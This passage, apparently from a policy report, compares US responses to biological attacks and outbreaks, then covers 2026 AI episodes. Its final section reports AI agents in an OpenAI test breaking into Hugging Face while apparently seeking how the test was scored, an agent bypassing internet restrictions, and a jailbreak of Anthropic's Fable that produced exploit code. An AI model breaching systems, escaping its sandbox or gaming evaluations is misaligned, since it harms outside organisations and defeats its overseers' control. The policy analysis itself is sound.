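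The laws did not drive scientists out of the field overall. Casman's team found that the number of papers rose after 2002, more institutions took part, and new authors arrived, although many of them soon left. Collaboration with foreign scientists grew for Ebola but shrank for some anthrax research.

*Biosecurity laws hobble research* reports long delays described by Lisa Hensley, a virologist at the Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland. In 1998 she had waited about a month for clearance to enter the most secure type of laboratory. By 2010 newcomers needed six to nine months before they could enter even the next level down. The federal laws account for only part of the longer wait, because the Army had added its own requirements. Hensley had also spent nine months trying to get a sample of the virus that had killed an American soldier in Afghanistan, because the sample was in Germany.

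Casadevall and Relman argue that lists of forbidden microbes could leave society more vulnerable to attacks and natural epidemics by slowing defensive research. The worry is reasonable, but nobody has shown that the rules delayed a vaccine or drug. In one survey that Morse cites, 93.4% of affected investigators agreed that the government should regulate these agents, though many feared that an accidental violation would damage their careers.

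### The Butler case

The prosecution of Thomas Butler gave them grounds for that fear. In January 2003 Butler, a plague researcher at Texas Tech University, reported that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing from his laboratory. Dozens of FBI agents went to Lubbock to look for them. Butler signed a statement saying he had accidentally destroyed the vials, then withdrew it and said agents had pressed him into signing it. Prosecutors eventually brought 69 charges. Some concerned the vials and his transport of plague samples, but many accused him of defrauding his university over payments for clinical trials.

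In December 2003 a jury acquitted him of lying about the vials and of most charges concerning plague. It convicted him on 47 counts, 44 concerning money and three concerning a package of plague samples he had sent to Tanzania without the required license and labeling. He served a two-year sentence, and an appeals court upheld the convictions.

Butler's supporters, who included Nobel laureates, thought the government had punished him for whatever else it could find after he reported a problem himself. Prosecutors could answer that rules on exporting plague bacteria apply to distinguished scientists too, and that a jury had heard the evidence. The case is a mixed example of over-enforcement, because none of the convictions was for either of the possession offenses of 2001. The scale of the FBI's response does seem to owe a lot to the letters, sent little more than a year earlier. The case may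 also have harmed security, because a system that relies on laboratories to report their own losses works badly if scientists are afraid to report them.

### Who sent the letters

The FBI spent years pursuing the wrong man, Steven Hatfill, a biodefense researcher who had worked at the Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland. In August 2002 Attorney General John Ashcroft publicly called him a "person of interest". Agents searched his home and followed him, and he lost his job. Hatfill sued, and in June 2008 the government settled for about $5.8 million. It formally cleared him that August.

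By then investigators were focusing on Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the same institute who worked on anthrax vaccines and had helped the FBI examine material from the letters. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, as prosecutors were preparing to charge him, so no court tested the evidence. The FBI announced the following week that he had been solely responsible, and the Justice Department closed the case in February 2010.

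Part of that evidence was genetic. The anthrax in the letters contained a few rare variants, and the FBI looked for them in more than a thousand samples of the Ames strain that it had collected from laboratories. The matches led to a flask of spores that Ivins kept. Many other people had had access to spores from the flask, but the FBI says it ruled them out by ordinary detective work. The FBI also cited the unusual hours Ivins spent alone in the laboratory at night shortly before the mailings, and emails about his mental state.

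The FBI asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to review the laboratory work. In February 2011 the council reported that the genetic results were consistent with the flask being the source but did not prove it, partly because the same variants might have arisen independently in another culture. It concluded that the science alone could not establish where the anthrax had come from. The FBI replied that its case had never relied on science alone. The council did not assess the rest of the evidence or judge whether Ivins was guilty.

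The case that some laboratory insider sent the letters is stronger than the case against Ivins, because relatively few laboratories had the Ames strain. Legislators in 2001 could not have known this, and they wrote rules aimed at the enemies they had in mind. The rules restrict groups such as fugitives, felons and citizens of hostile states. Ivins, a career government scientist with no criminal record, belonged to none of these groups and kept his access to anthrax for years under the new rules.

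### Did the response create more insiders?

Critics of the expansion in biodefense research charge that the government gave many more people the kind of access the attacker had, by paying for more laboratories and training more people to work in them. They are concerned mainly with high-containment laboratories, which operate at the upper two of four biosafety levels. Level 3 is for work with germs that can cause serious disease when inhaled, and much anthrax research is done at this level. Level 4 is for work with exotic and often untreatable infections such as Ebola.

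GAO counted 15 level 4 laboratories, including at least one still being planned, compared with five before the 2001 attacks. The Congressional Research Service estimates that level 4 floor space, built or planned, has grown about twelvefold since 2004. The Army's institute at Fort Detrick was itself getting a $683 million expansion.

The number of level 3 laboratories is much less certain. The Scientist reports that 1,362 were registered with the CDC in 2008, while an earlier federal estimate was 630 for levels 3 and 4 combined. Laboratories that do not handle select agents do not have to register, and none of the 12 federal agencies that GAO surveyed was responsible for counting them all.

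GAO found that several agencies had each paid for the laboratories they thought they needed, over several budget years, but nobody had worked out how many the country needed. No agency was responsible for judging the total risk either. GAO recommended that the White House put one body in charge of both tasks. Its follow-up, *Assessment of the Nation's Need Is Missing*, repeated the point and warned that the lack of national standards for building and running these laboratories increased the risk of accidents.

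Defenders of the expansion reply that the country was short of laboratory space in 2001 and that NIAID needed more to develop medical countermeasures. GAO itself calls the lack of a plan in the first emergency understandable. Many institutions registered to hold select agents are public health laboratories, which a country needs to identify the next attack or outbreak quickly. Background checks are also an improvement on 2001, when federal law required none for people who worked with these agents. In *Bioterrorism*, an editorial published ten years after the letters, Imperiale and Casadevall (2011) called the oversight of research "functional and robust".

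The defenders can also point out that, according to Morse, laboratories sent the government 727 reports of losses and releases between 2004 and 2010 but none of theft. Laboratories made 3,412 transfers of select agents in that period and lost one shipment, which the FBI concluded had been destroyed at a shipping facility. This record is good evidence that laboratories rarely mislay agents, but much weaker evidence about theft by insiders, because GAO found that available technology made it difficult to control inventories of biological agents. Bacteria multiply, so a scientist could take a tiny amount without leaving a shortage to report.

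The total risk from insiders is roughly the number of people with access multiplied by the average chance that one of them will misuse it. If the number of people doubled after 2001, the new checks would have had to halve the average chance to keep the total the same. The critics are right that the expansion gave more people this kind of access, but nobody knows whether it made an attack more likely. There is no count of people with access before the 2002 law, because possession was unregulated, and the chance of misuse is too small to estimate from a single attack.

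### Rules for people who already have access

After 2001 some laboratories, including the Army's, set up personnel reliability programs, which keep checking whether people with access to dangerous agents can be trusted. The government made such checks a general requirement for the most dangerous agents only after the FBI accused Ivins. In January 2009, five months after the accusation, President Bush ordered a review of laboratory security. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Bioterrorism*, President Obama ordered in July 2010 that select agents be ranked by danger, and a final rule came on 5 October 2012, 11 years after the letters.

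The 2012 rule put the most dangerous agents, including anthrax, Ebola, plague and smallpox, in a new Tier 1. A federal panel had chosen 13 agents for the tier. Anyone who wants to work with them must pass a suitability assessment as well as the FBI's database check, and the employer must keep assessing that person afterwards. Laboratories must train staff every year to notice and report suspicious behavior. They must also restrict access outside normal working hours, a requirement that would have applied to the night work the FBI cited as evidence against Ivins. The rule also removed some other agents from the list, which partly addressed scientists' complaints that the old rules treated every listed agent alike.

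GAO reported in 2009 that nobody had evaluated what the existing personnel reliability programs cost or whether they worked. Such programs are hard to evaluate because the people they are meant to catch are so rare. If one of the 15,300 people with approval in 2009 were dangerous, a screening program that wrongly flagged only 1% of the rest would put about 153 harmless people under suspicion and might still miss the dangerous one.

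## Do biological attacks and outbreaks usually change policy?

The anthrax letters led to new funding and laws within a year. Other biological attacks and outbreaks have usually led to much smaller or much later changes. In 1984 a religious group poisoned more than 750 people in Oregon, and no federal law followed. COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans, yet over five years passed before a president ordered broad restrictions on the kind of research that some officials and scientists suspect started it.

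### What the theories predict

The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in a 1984 book about how issues reach the government's agenda. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) describes his model as three streams: problems competing for attention, proposals that specialists have already worked out, and politics (the national mood, interest groups and which party is in power). A policy window opens when someone joins all three. A disaster can draw attention to a problem overnight, but nobody can design a good law that fast. Kingdon's model therefore predicts that most of what passes soon after an attack will be proposals that predate it.

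Thomas Birkland later narrowed the term "focusing event" to sudden, fairly rare events that harm or threaten a particular place or group and that policymakers and the public learn of at almost the same time. An event with all these features should change policy more than a deadlier one that lacks some of them.

Birkland's *After Disaster* drew on earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, so attacks and epidemics are a new test of his findings. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland 1998) reports that most of the disasters and accidents he studied changed which issues dominated debate in their field. But debate often leads to little new policy. After school shootings, people blamed guns, video games, lax parenting and much else. According to *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland 2019), Congress mainly passed harsher penalties and funding for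 school security, both within its constitutional powers.

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that the federal government grew in the twentieth century mainly through the two world wars and the Great Depression. Its powers shrank after each crisis but never to their pre-crisis level, a pattern he called a "ratchet effect", according to Econlib. If this pattern holds, emergency powers will outlast the emergency.

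Higgs is concerned with authority and the people who get used to exercising it more than with spending. In the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, he points to the lawyers and academics who served in wartime Washington and kept their contacts and their taste for power for decades. He also does not accept that his hypothesis must fit every case, which is reasonable for a historian but makes it hard to refute.

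### Six events compared

The table below covers only American responses. It includes the Tokyo attack by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which used the chemical nerve agent sarin, because the cult had also tried to use anthrax and American officials treated the attack as a warning about biological weapons.

| Event | Harm | Main suspects at the time | Proposals already available | What changed in the United States | How soon |
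|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajneeshee poisonings, 1984 | 751 ill, no deaths | Restaurant staff, then the cult a year later | Little on access to pathogens | No federal law | No change |
| Aum Shinrikyo, 1995 | 13 deaths | The cult, within days | A counterterrorism bill and plans for civilian biodefense | A presidential directive, then a counterterrorism law | 3 months for the directive, 13 for the law |
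| Anthrax letters, 2001 | 5 deaths, 17 others ill | Foreign terrorists at first | Many, on both policing and biodefense | New crimes, large budgets, laboratory rules | Weeks for the crimes, 3 months for the money, 8 for the rules |
| Ricin letters, 2003–04 | No illness | An unidentified American angry about trucking rules | Project BioShield, already before Congress | No law clearly due to the letters | No clear change |
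| Ricin letters, 2013 | No serious illness | Americans, arrested within weeks | Mail screening, already in place | No notable law | No change |
| COVID-19, from 2020 | Over a million American deaths | Either a laboratory or an animal market in China | Relief programs and older rules on risky research | Emergency spending, later some prevention | About 6 weeks for spending, up to 5 years for prevention |

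Birkland looks for the effects of an event in the two years after it. Within that window, only the anthrax letters led to both large biodefense budgets and lasting rules. The sample is tiny, and the two sets of ricin letters harmed almost nobody, so these cases cannot reliably show how often attacks and outbreaks change policy. They can still show what the anthrax case had that the others lacked.

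### Oregon, 1984

In September 1984, followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated food with salmonella at ten restaurants and a grocery store in The Dalles, Oregon. They ran a rural commune and had fallen out with the county government over land. The attack was apparently a rehearsal for a plan to win control of the county government by making other residents too ill to vote in the November election. Forty-five people went to hospital, according to *Lest We Forget* (Pravecek, 2011), a study of past bioterrorism for the US Air Force.

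State and federal health investigators found no evidence of deliberate contamination and blamed restaurant workers for not washing their hands. A year later, the guru accused a former follower of the attack and in doing so admitted the group's role. Officials then decided not to publish the usual report on the outbreak, because they had seen how easy the attack was and didn't want to encourage imitators.

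Far more people fell ill than in the anthrax attack, but the public did not learn it was an attack until long after the outbreak had ended. This fits Birkland's definition well. Pravecek thinks the lack of a report also did harm, because a report would have exposed how easily the group had bought pathogens. One of its suppliers was the American Type Culture Collection, which later sent plague bacteria to Larry Wayne Harris. An earlier warning might have brought forward the 1996 rules on such transfers, although a technical report that had no political attention could just as easily have gone unread.

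### Tokyo, 1995

When Aum Shinrikyo released sarin on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995, some Americans had been waiting for such an event. *Terrorists and biological weapons* (Wright, 2006) describes how Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning geneticist, and a few allies in government had spent the early 1990s trying to interest Washington in protecting civilians from biological attack. In November 1993 one of those allies, the public health official Frank Young, helped organize an exercise about an anthrax attack on a subway. He concluded that civilian defenses were "woefully inadequate", but budgets and policy barely changed.

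U.S. policy changed somewhat after the 1995 Tokyo subway attack. Richard Clarke, who ran counterterrorism policy at the White House, called an emergency meeting, and HHS attended for the first time. In June, President Clinton issued a secret directive that Clarke's staff had drafted. It put the Public Health Service in charge of preparing a medical response to a major terrorist attack, and it made defense against nuclear, biological and chemical terrorism a top priority. Clinton had also sent Congress a counterterrorism bill in February 1995, before the attack. Congress didn't act on it until that spring, and he signed a version in April 1996.

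We can't tell how much of this was due to Aum, because the Oklahoma City bombing killed 168 people a month later. Wright credits the Tokyo attack with officials' new interest in biological weapons, and a former CIA counterterrorism official told her the same. The attack made less of an impression on the public, and the New York Times worried more about what Clinton's bill would do to civil liberties.

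Specialists also disagreed. Milton Leitenberg, an arms control expert, told the Senate that Aum had failed to produce a working biological weapon despite almost unlimited money, which suggested that small groups would find it very hard. Lederberg instead concluded that a taboo had weakened. He called for the country's main health research institutions to lead a research program to defend against both deliberate and natural disease. The government did not build a program on that scale in 1995, but the expansion of NIH research after the anthrax letters looks a lot like what he proposed.

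An attack can also help lawmakers pass measures aimed at groups that had no part in it. After the same attack, Japan's parliament revised the law on religious organizations on 8 December 1995, for the first time in 44 years. The Los Angeles Times' *Japanese Parliament Tightens Control of Religious Groups* (1995) reports that the revision required such groups to submit detailed financial documents and gave the Education Ministry authority over those active in more than one prefecture. But according to the Religion in Modern Asia Newsletter's *Revised Religious Corporations Law*, many also saw it as a measure against Soka Gakkai, an older religious group that had nothing to do with the attack.

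### COVID-19

COVID-19 is the hardest case to reconcile with the view that enough harm will force a government to prevent a repeat. DeLeo and colleagues argue that it was never a focusing event in Birkland's sense, because it built up over weeks, affected the whole world, and was known to health officials before the public. It still took over the policy agenda completely.

Their statistical model of disease outbreaks from 1995 to 2020 also suggests that congressional attention depends on much more than the number of people who fall ill. A rise of about eight human cases of bird flu went with roughly a third more mentions of emerging diseases in the Congressional Record, the official transcript of debates. A rise of about 1.7 million COVID-19 cases went with an increase in mentions only two to three times as large. A few cases of a frightening disease can worry legislators a good deal, apparently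 because they are thinking about what might come next.

An $8.3 billion package for the agencies fighting COVID-19 became law on 6 March 2020, about six weeks after the first American case. The $2 trillion CARES Act followed three weeks later, with payments to individuals, loans to businesses and support for hospitals. By mid-August, Congress had enacted eleven COVID-19 laws, which paid for tests and medical care, kept firms and households solvent, and loosened the rules of existing programs. DeLeo and colleagues found that Congress had designed none of them to prevent another pandemic.

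That count stops in the autumn of 2020, too early in the emergency to expect Congress to have finished responding. Congress did more after that, but still not much. In March 2022 President Biden asked for $88 billion over five years to prepare for future pandemics, and Congress did not provide it. That December, Congress created a White House office for pandemic preparedness and barred HHS from funding research on the riskiest pathogens in countries of concern.

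The broadest restriction on research came on 5 May 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14292. It covers "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that could make a pathogen more harmful or contagious. The order required agencies to stop funding this research in countries such as China and Iran, and to suspend federal funding for it elsewhere until the government had a new policy. It also called for the government to revise its rules on synthesis screening.

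Kingdon's model explains the delay fairly well. The proposals predated the pandemic. The Obama administration had paused funding for some of this research in 2014, after a series of accidents at government laboratories, and the first Trump administration had lifted the pause in 2017. But after 2020 there was no agreement about the problem. Stricter laboratory rules are an obvious response if the virus came from a laboratory, but they would do nothing about a virus that came from an animal market. CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal published at West Point, notes that the question remains unsettled. A political decision ended the delay while the evidence was still inconclusive. Trump's second administration endorsed the laboratory theory in April 2025 and issued the order a few weeks later. The change may not last, because an order is easier to reverse than an act of Congress.

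Higgs's ratchet theory does not fit the pandemic very well either. Econlib used it to warn that the government's expansion would last, as it had after September 11 and the financial crisis. But most of the relief programs ended, the federal public health emergency expired in May 2023, and many states passed laws that limited health officials' emergency powers. The theory fits the response to the anthrax letters better. Funding fluctuated, but the select agent rules and the possession offenses are still in force. The biodefense programs also created companies and officials with a lasting interest in them, which is the kind of legacy Higgs describes.

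### Why five deaths had such an effect

Kingdon thought that people can dismiss one disaster as a fluke but tend to treat two in quick succession as a trend. Birkland applies this to the autumn of 2001, when the first anthrax letters were postmarked a week after the September 11 attacks and nobody knew whether they were connected to the hijackings. Research reviewed by DeLeo and colleagues likewise suggests that single events rarely create opportunities to change policy, and that these opportunities arise as experience with a problem builds up.

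The letters also went to the news media and to lawmakers, including Tom Daschle, the Senate majority leader. Heyman's *Lessons from the Anthrax Attacks* records that parts of Congress and the Supreme Court closed temporarily. The FBI opened over 8,000 investigations into possible weapons of mass destruction between October and December 2001, compared with 257 in all of 2000. Many legislators had been close to the attack, and Kingdon listed policymakers' personal experience among the things that can push a problem onto the agenda. Birkland prefers to treat personal experience as separate from focusing events, but the two coincided in 2001.

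Finally, the letters read like the work of foreign terrorists, with phrases such as "Death to America" and "Allah is great". The country was already at war and readily believed this, and legislators easily agreed on an enemy. The debate in October 2001 would probably have been much more awkward if the FBI had already concluded, as it eventually did, that an American government scientist had sent the letters.

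The ricin letters help test which of these conditions mattered. In October 2003 a package of ricin turned up at a mail facility in South Carolina, with a note from someone who objected to new limits on truck drivers' hours. Screeners found a similar letter addressed to the White House the following month. In February 2004 ricin appeared in the mailroom of Bill Frist, then the Senate majority leader, and Senate office buildings closed for several days. Nobody fell ill, and the FBI never charged anyone. The Senate passed the Project BioShield bill that May, but Bush had proposed the program more than a year earlier, so the letters can have done little more than speed its passage.

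The 2013 ricin letters are closer in timing to the 2001 anthrax letters because they came to light just after a terrorist attack. News that screeners had intercepted a letter to Senator Roger Wicker of Mississippi broke on 16 April, the day after bombs at the Boston Marathon killed three people. Another letter was addressed to President Obama. The FBI first arrested the wrong man, but within two weeks it had charged a Mississippi man who was later sentenced to 25 years in prison. A Texas woman sent more ricin letters that May. Despite the prominent targets and renewed public concern about Islamist terrorism, Congress passed no notable law in response.

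So prominent targets and a recent terrorist attack are not enough to change policy, even together. The comparison with 2001 is loose, because the Boston bombing was far smaller than September 11. But the biggest difference is that the ricin letters killed nobody. An American suspect was also soon in custody in 2013, which left little reason to expect a campaign of attacks. Mail screening had become routine after 2001 and had largely worked, so advocates had no obvious failure to fix.

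Policy change after the anthrax letters was also easier because many proposals already existed. Birkland argues that the political right had wanted many of the PATRIOT Act's provisions for years. Lederberg and his allies had been making the case for civilian biodefense for a decade. September 11 and the letters gave both groups a justification that few in Congress wanted to dispute. Congress had already passed much of the legislation by the time the commission on the September 11 attacks began investigating what had gone wrong, more than a year after the attacks.

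### The road to Iraq

The letters may have had their largest effect on foreign policy. The journalist and terrorism historian Peter Bergen argues in the September 2026 CTC Sentinel that they shaped President Bush's understanding of the threat, because they seemed to show that terrorists were already using weapons of mass destruction inside the United States. Vice President Dick Cheney began traveling with a full biohazard suit. In March 2003 the United States invaded Iraq in the false belief that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction and might give them to al-Qaeda. The war and the violence that followed killed about 200,000 Iraqi civilians and 4,418 American service members.

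The letters did not cause the war. Bergen himself reports that Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary, was pressing for an attack on Iraq immediately after September 11, before the first anthrax diagnosis. The CIA also discovered that Osama bin Laden had met a Pakistani nuclear scientist, who sketched a bomb for him. The fear that Saddam would arm terrorists predated the Bush administration. Wright recounts that Richard Danzig, a senior Navy official under Clinton, had suggested that Saddam might use terrorists to deliver biological weapons.

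The letters more plausibly made an existing theory about Iraq feel like an observed fact. Officials who already worried about Iraq could point to dead Americans and a contaminated Senate building, and skeptics could not say who was responsible. The FBI named Bruce Ivins as the sender in 2008, more than five years after the invasion of Iraq. Kingdon's model usually concerns domestic policy, but it also fits this case, because people who already had a proposal attached it to the attack before anyone understood what had happened.

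Bergen adds that knowing a little more history might have calmed Bush's officials. Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists and hundreds of millions of dollars, yet its sarin attack on a crowded subway killed 13 people. But that history would have been a poor guide to the anthrax letters, because one expert with access to a government laboratory was enough to kill five people and frighten the country.

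### What a new attack would need to share

The 2001 anthrax letters led to new criminal offenses, new rules and billions of dollars in spending. They show how much the United States can do after a small biological attack, but they are a poor guide to how much it usually does. The ricin letters led to arrests and a few hearings, and nothing else. They are the closer match for the most likely first AI-assisted attack, a small one using a toxin.

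The United States would probably respond on the scale of 2001 only if somebody died and the public quickly learned that the deaths were deliberate. People would also need a reason to expect more attacks. In 2001 they had one because September 11 had just happened and the sender was unknown. A quick arrest would weaken that expectation. An attack on Congress or the press would make a large response more likely, and so would a suspect whom both parties already regard as an enemy. Judging by 2013, though, these factors seem to matter much less when nobody is hurt.

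AI could make even a small attack more likely to change policy. A lone poisoner is a police matter once caught. But if a chatbot with millions of users had given the poisoner useful help, people could reasonably ask who else was getting it, and one attack might start to look like a trend. The chat logs might also provide an early, simple account of the cause, which the Rajneeshee outbreak lacked for a year and COVID-19 still lacks. That account could be wrong, since many people drew the wrong conclusion from the anthrax letters in 2001 even though investigators had the letters themselves.

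## How did Washington react to the AI alarms of 2026?

Two alarms in the summer of 2026 tested how the federal government deals with AI companies when it has to act quickly. In June the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models after officials heard of a way around their safeguards, and Anthropic withdrew both worldwide. In July AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The White House eventually responded with a voluntary agreement. Both alarms concerned hacking, but officials responding to an AI-assisted biological attack would deal with the same companies under much the same laws.

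### From a voluntary order to a withdrawal

In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, and gave access only to selected organizations so that they could fix their own systems first. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) reports that some of these organizations warned that the model could endanger critical infrastructure. Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, suggested that developers should have to prove a model safe before release, as drug companies do with new drugs.

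Others close to the administration opposed this. The White House abruptly postponed an executive order in late May, then issued a nearly identical one on 2 June (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The order gave agencies until 1 August to design a framework for developers to consult the government before releasing a model (Latham & Watkins, 2026). Officials could examine a model for up to a month, but developers could decline to take part. The order also expressly disclaimed any authority to require licenses for AI models, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

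The Commerce Department imposed a license requirement ten days later. On 9 June Anthropic had released two versions of a new model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found prompts that led Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

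On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this on a call with White House officials about something else. The officials referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the response to Mythos because he feared attacks on the financial system. Fortune (2026) reports that Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including models from Anthropic's competitors. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

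Officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but no details. The demand to bar foreign users came later, in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that arrived at 5:21 p.m. and took effect at once. Some accounts mistakenly attach the 90-minute deadline to that demand. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

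### What the order restricted

The government restricted both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, while Anthropic's older models stayed available. Published accounts differ on this point. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, mentions only Fable 5, while Leicht and Phillips-Robins write of a ban on Mythos. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, which carries Bloomberg's report on a copy of the letter, quotes a license requirement for "the Mythos or Fable models".

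The letter required Anthropic to get a license before giving either model to any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including its own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide, which the letter had not ordered. If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality, Americans would have kept full access. This limit would matter after a biological attack, because such an order would not cover an American attacker.

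The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which lets it tell a single company, confidentially and without warning, that it now needs a license for a particular export. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter cited a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation against exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

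Both grounds hold only if letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. A Fable user sends a question over the internet and gets an answer, but never receives the model's trained parameters. Mayer Brown notes that in three advisory opinions since 2009, Commerce had treated remote use of software as outside export control. Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought the department didn't have it.

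Commerce could reply that a foreign company can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers to enough questions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. With effort, people can also reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the regulations do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Rozenshtein (2026) was more sympathetic in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* and called the authority plausible.

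A legal technology company that used Fable and had employees in Canada sued over the restrictions on 23 June. Commerce lifted them a week later, which left a court little reason to decide whether they were legal. Officials could therefore use the same kind of letter again after a biological attack. The provision on military intelligence would be a poor fit for a lone domestic attacker, but the one on emerging technology is broad enough that officials would probably at least try.

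### Was the government right to act?

The administration argued that it had tried persuasion first. David Sacks, its former AI czar, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the government then acted "reluctantly", according to Tom's Hardware. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a White House official said "our hands were tied". Officials also told Axios that they singled out Anthropic because no other company's model had reached the level of Mythos.

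According to the White House, Anthropic had earlier given an organization with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party access to Mythos, and the administration had threatened export controls in response. A source close to Anthropic said that the organization was a global telecommunications company and that Anthropic had cut off its access without needing the threat. If officials believed that Anthropic was careless about who could use Mythos, that would help explain their impatience in June. If the flaw in Fable had been as serious as they feared, each day of negotiation would have given attackers more time to use it.

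The published evidence suggests that it was much less serious. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models Anthropic tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models, could also reproduce the one exploit that had been demonstrated. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But Katie Moussouris, a security executive who saw Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, also thought the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders ask every day. Lutnick's letter contained no technical reasons to think otherwise.

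Some people who disagreed about the danger agreed that the process was poor. Bullock takes no position on whether the order was wise, but he objects that the government improvised it from laws written for other purposes and gave the company no due process. He proposes a federal framework like the Great American AI Act, a draft bill that he thinks needs changes. Leicht and Phillips-Robins complain of "unknown standards, obscure rules, and contested legal authority" and suspect that passing such a review may depend partly on getting along with officials. Some of Axios' reporting supports that suspicion. One source familiar with the administration's thinking said that if Anthropic could not make its models jailbreak-proof, the solution might simply be a change of attitude.

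CEPA, a foreign policy research institute, argues that the order also hurt cyber defenders, who lost access to the models along with everyone else, and angered Europeans. Suddenly withdrawing a model after a biological attack could similarly hurt hospitals or vaccine researchers who had come to rely on it.

Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to stop a dangerous release. Two days before the order, Amodei had called for mandatory outside testing of models for several dangers, including biological weapons, as Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) asked for a process set out in statute and based on technical facts. The two sides were closer on the power itself than their quarrel suggested, and Congress had not yet set rules for using it.

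### How the restrictions ended

Lutnick began to relax the order on 26 June. A second letter let a list of approved American organizations use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Fable stayed restricted. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable returned the next day.

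Also on 26 June, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a short list of partners that the government had approved, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Leicht and Phillips-Robins say that the administration barred a public release. Mayer Brown says that the government asked OpenAI to limit the release and OpenAI agreed, which fits OpenAI's own account better. After what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier, there may have been little difference between a request and a ban. One person familiar with the June order had already told Axios that it was "a de-facto licensing regime".

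According to DW, Anthropic agreed in return for the release to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions. Anthropic also promised government testers expanded early access and trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

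This looks a little like the ratchet that Higgs described. The emergency measure ended within three weeks, but the company was left with new obligations and a standing threat. But a promise made under pressure is easier to abandon than a statute, and a later administration might choose not to enforce it.

### The breach of Hugging Face

The second alarm began with a real intrusion, which OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. On 20 July OpenAI found that the attack was probably the work of its own agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks using tools such as a web browser) and moved to contain them.

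A fuller account came on 26 August, when OpenAI published its report alongside others by Redwood Research and METR, which both study AI risks. METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during a test of hacking skills, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack, and they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. Nobody had asked them to break into another company, so the breach raises questions about misalignment that the June episode did not.

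The companies made the first changes. On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, which had disclosed in July that its models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests, suspended outside hacking evaluations and some of its riskier training for several weeks.

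OpenAI went further in September. Press Trust of India reported that an agent in training had bypassed restrictions on internet access on 20 September, and that OpenAI was pausing all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters then relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved its next model's public release, which had been planned for October.

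Federal inquiries moved more slowly. Senator Josh Hawley opened one into the breach in September, according to Axios. On 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reports that this investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so it was probably not a response to the breach.

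President Trump refused to slow the industry down. On 12 September, Amodei called for companies and governments to control the pace of AI development, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed. Within days, Trump said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. On 26 September, he said that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes".

Three days later Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee responsible for safety. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". On the day of the signing he promised never to "stifle" AI. On 4 October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force",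 as Gizmodo reported.

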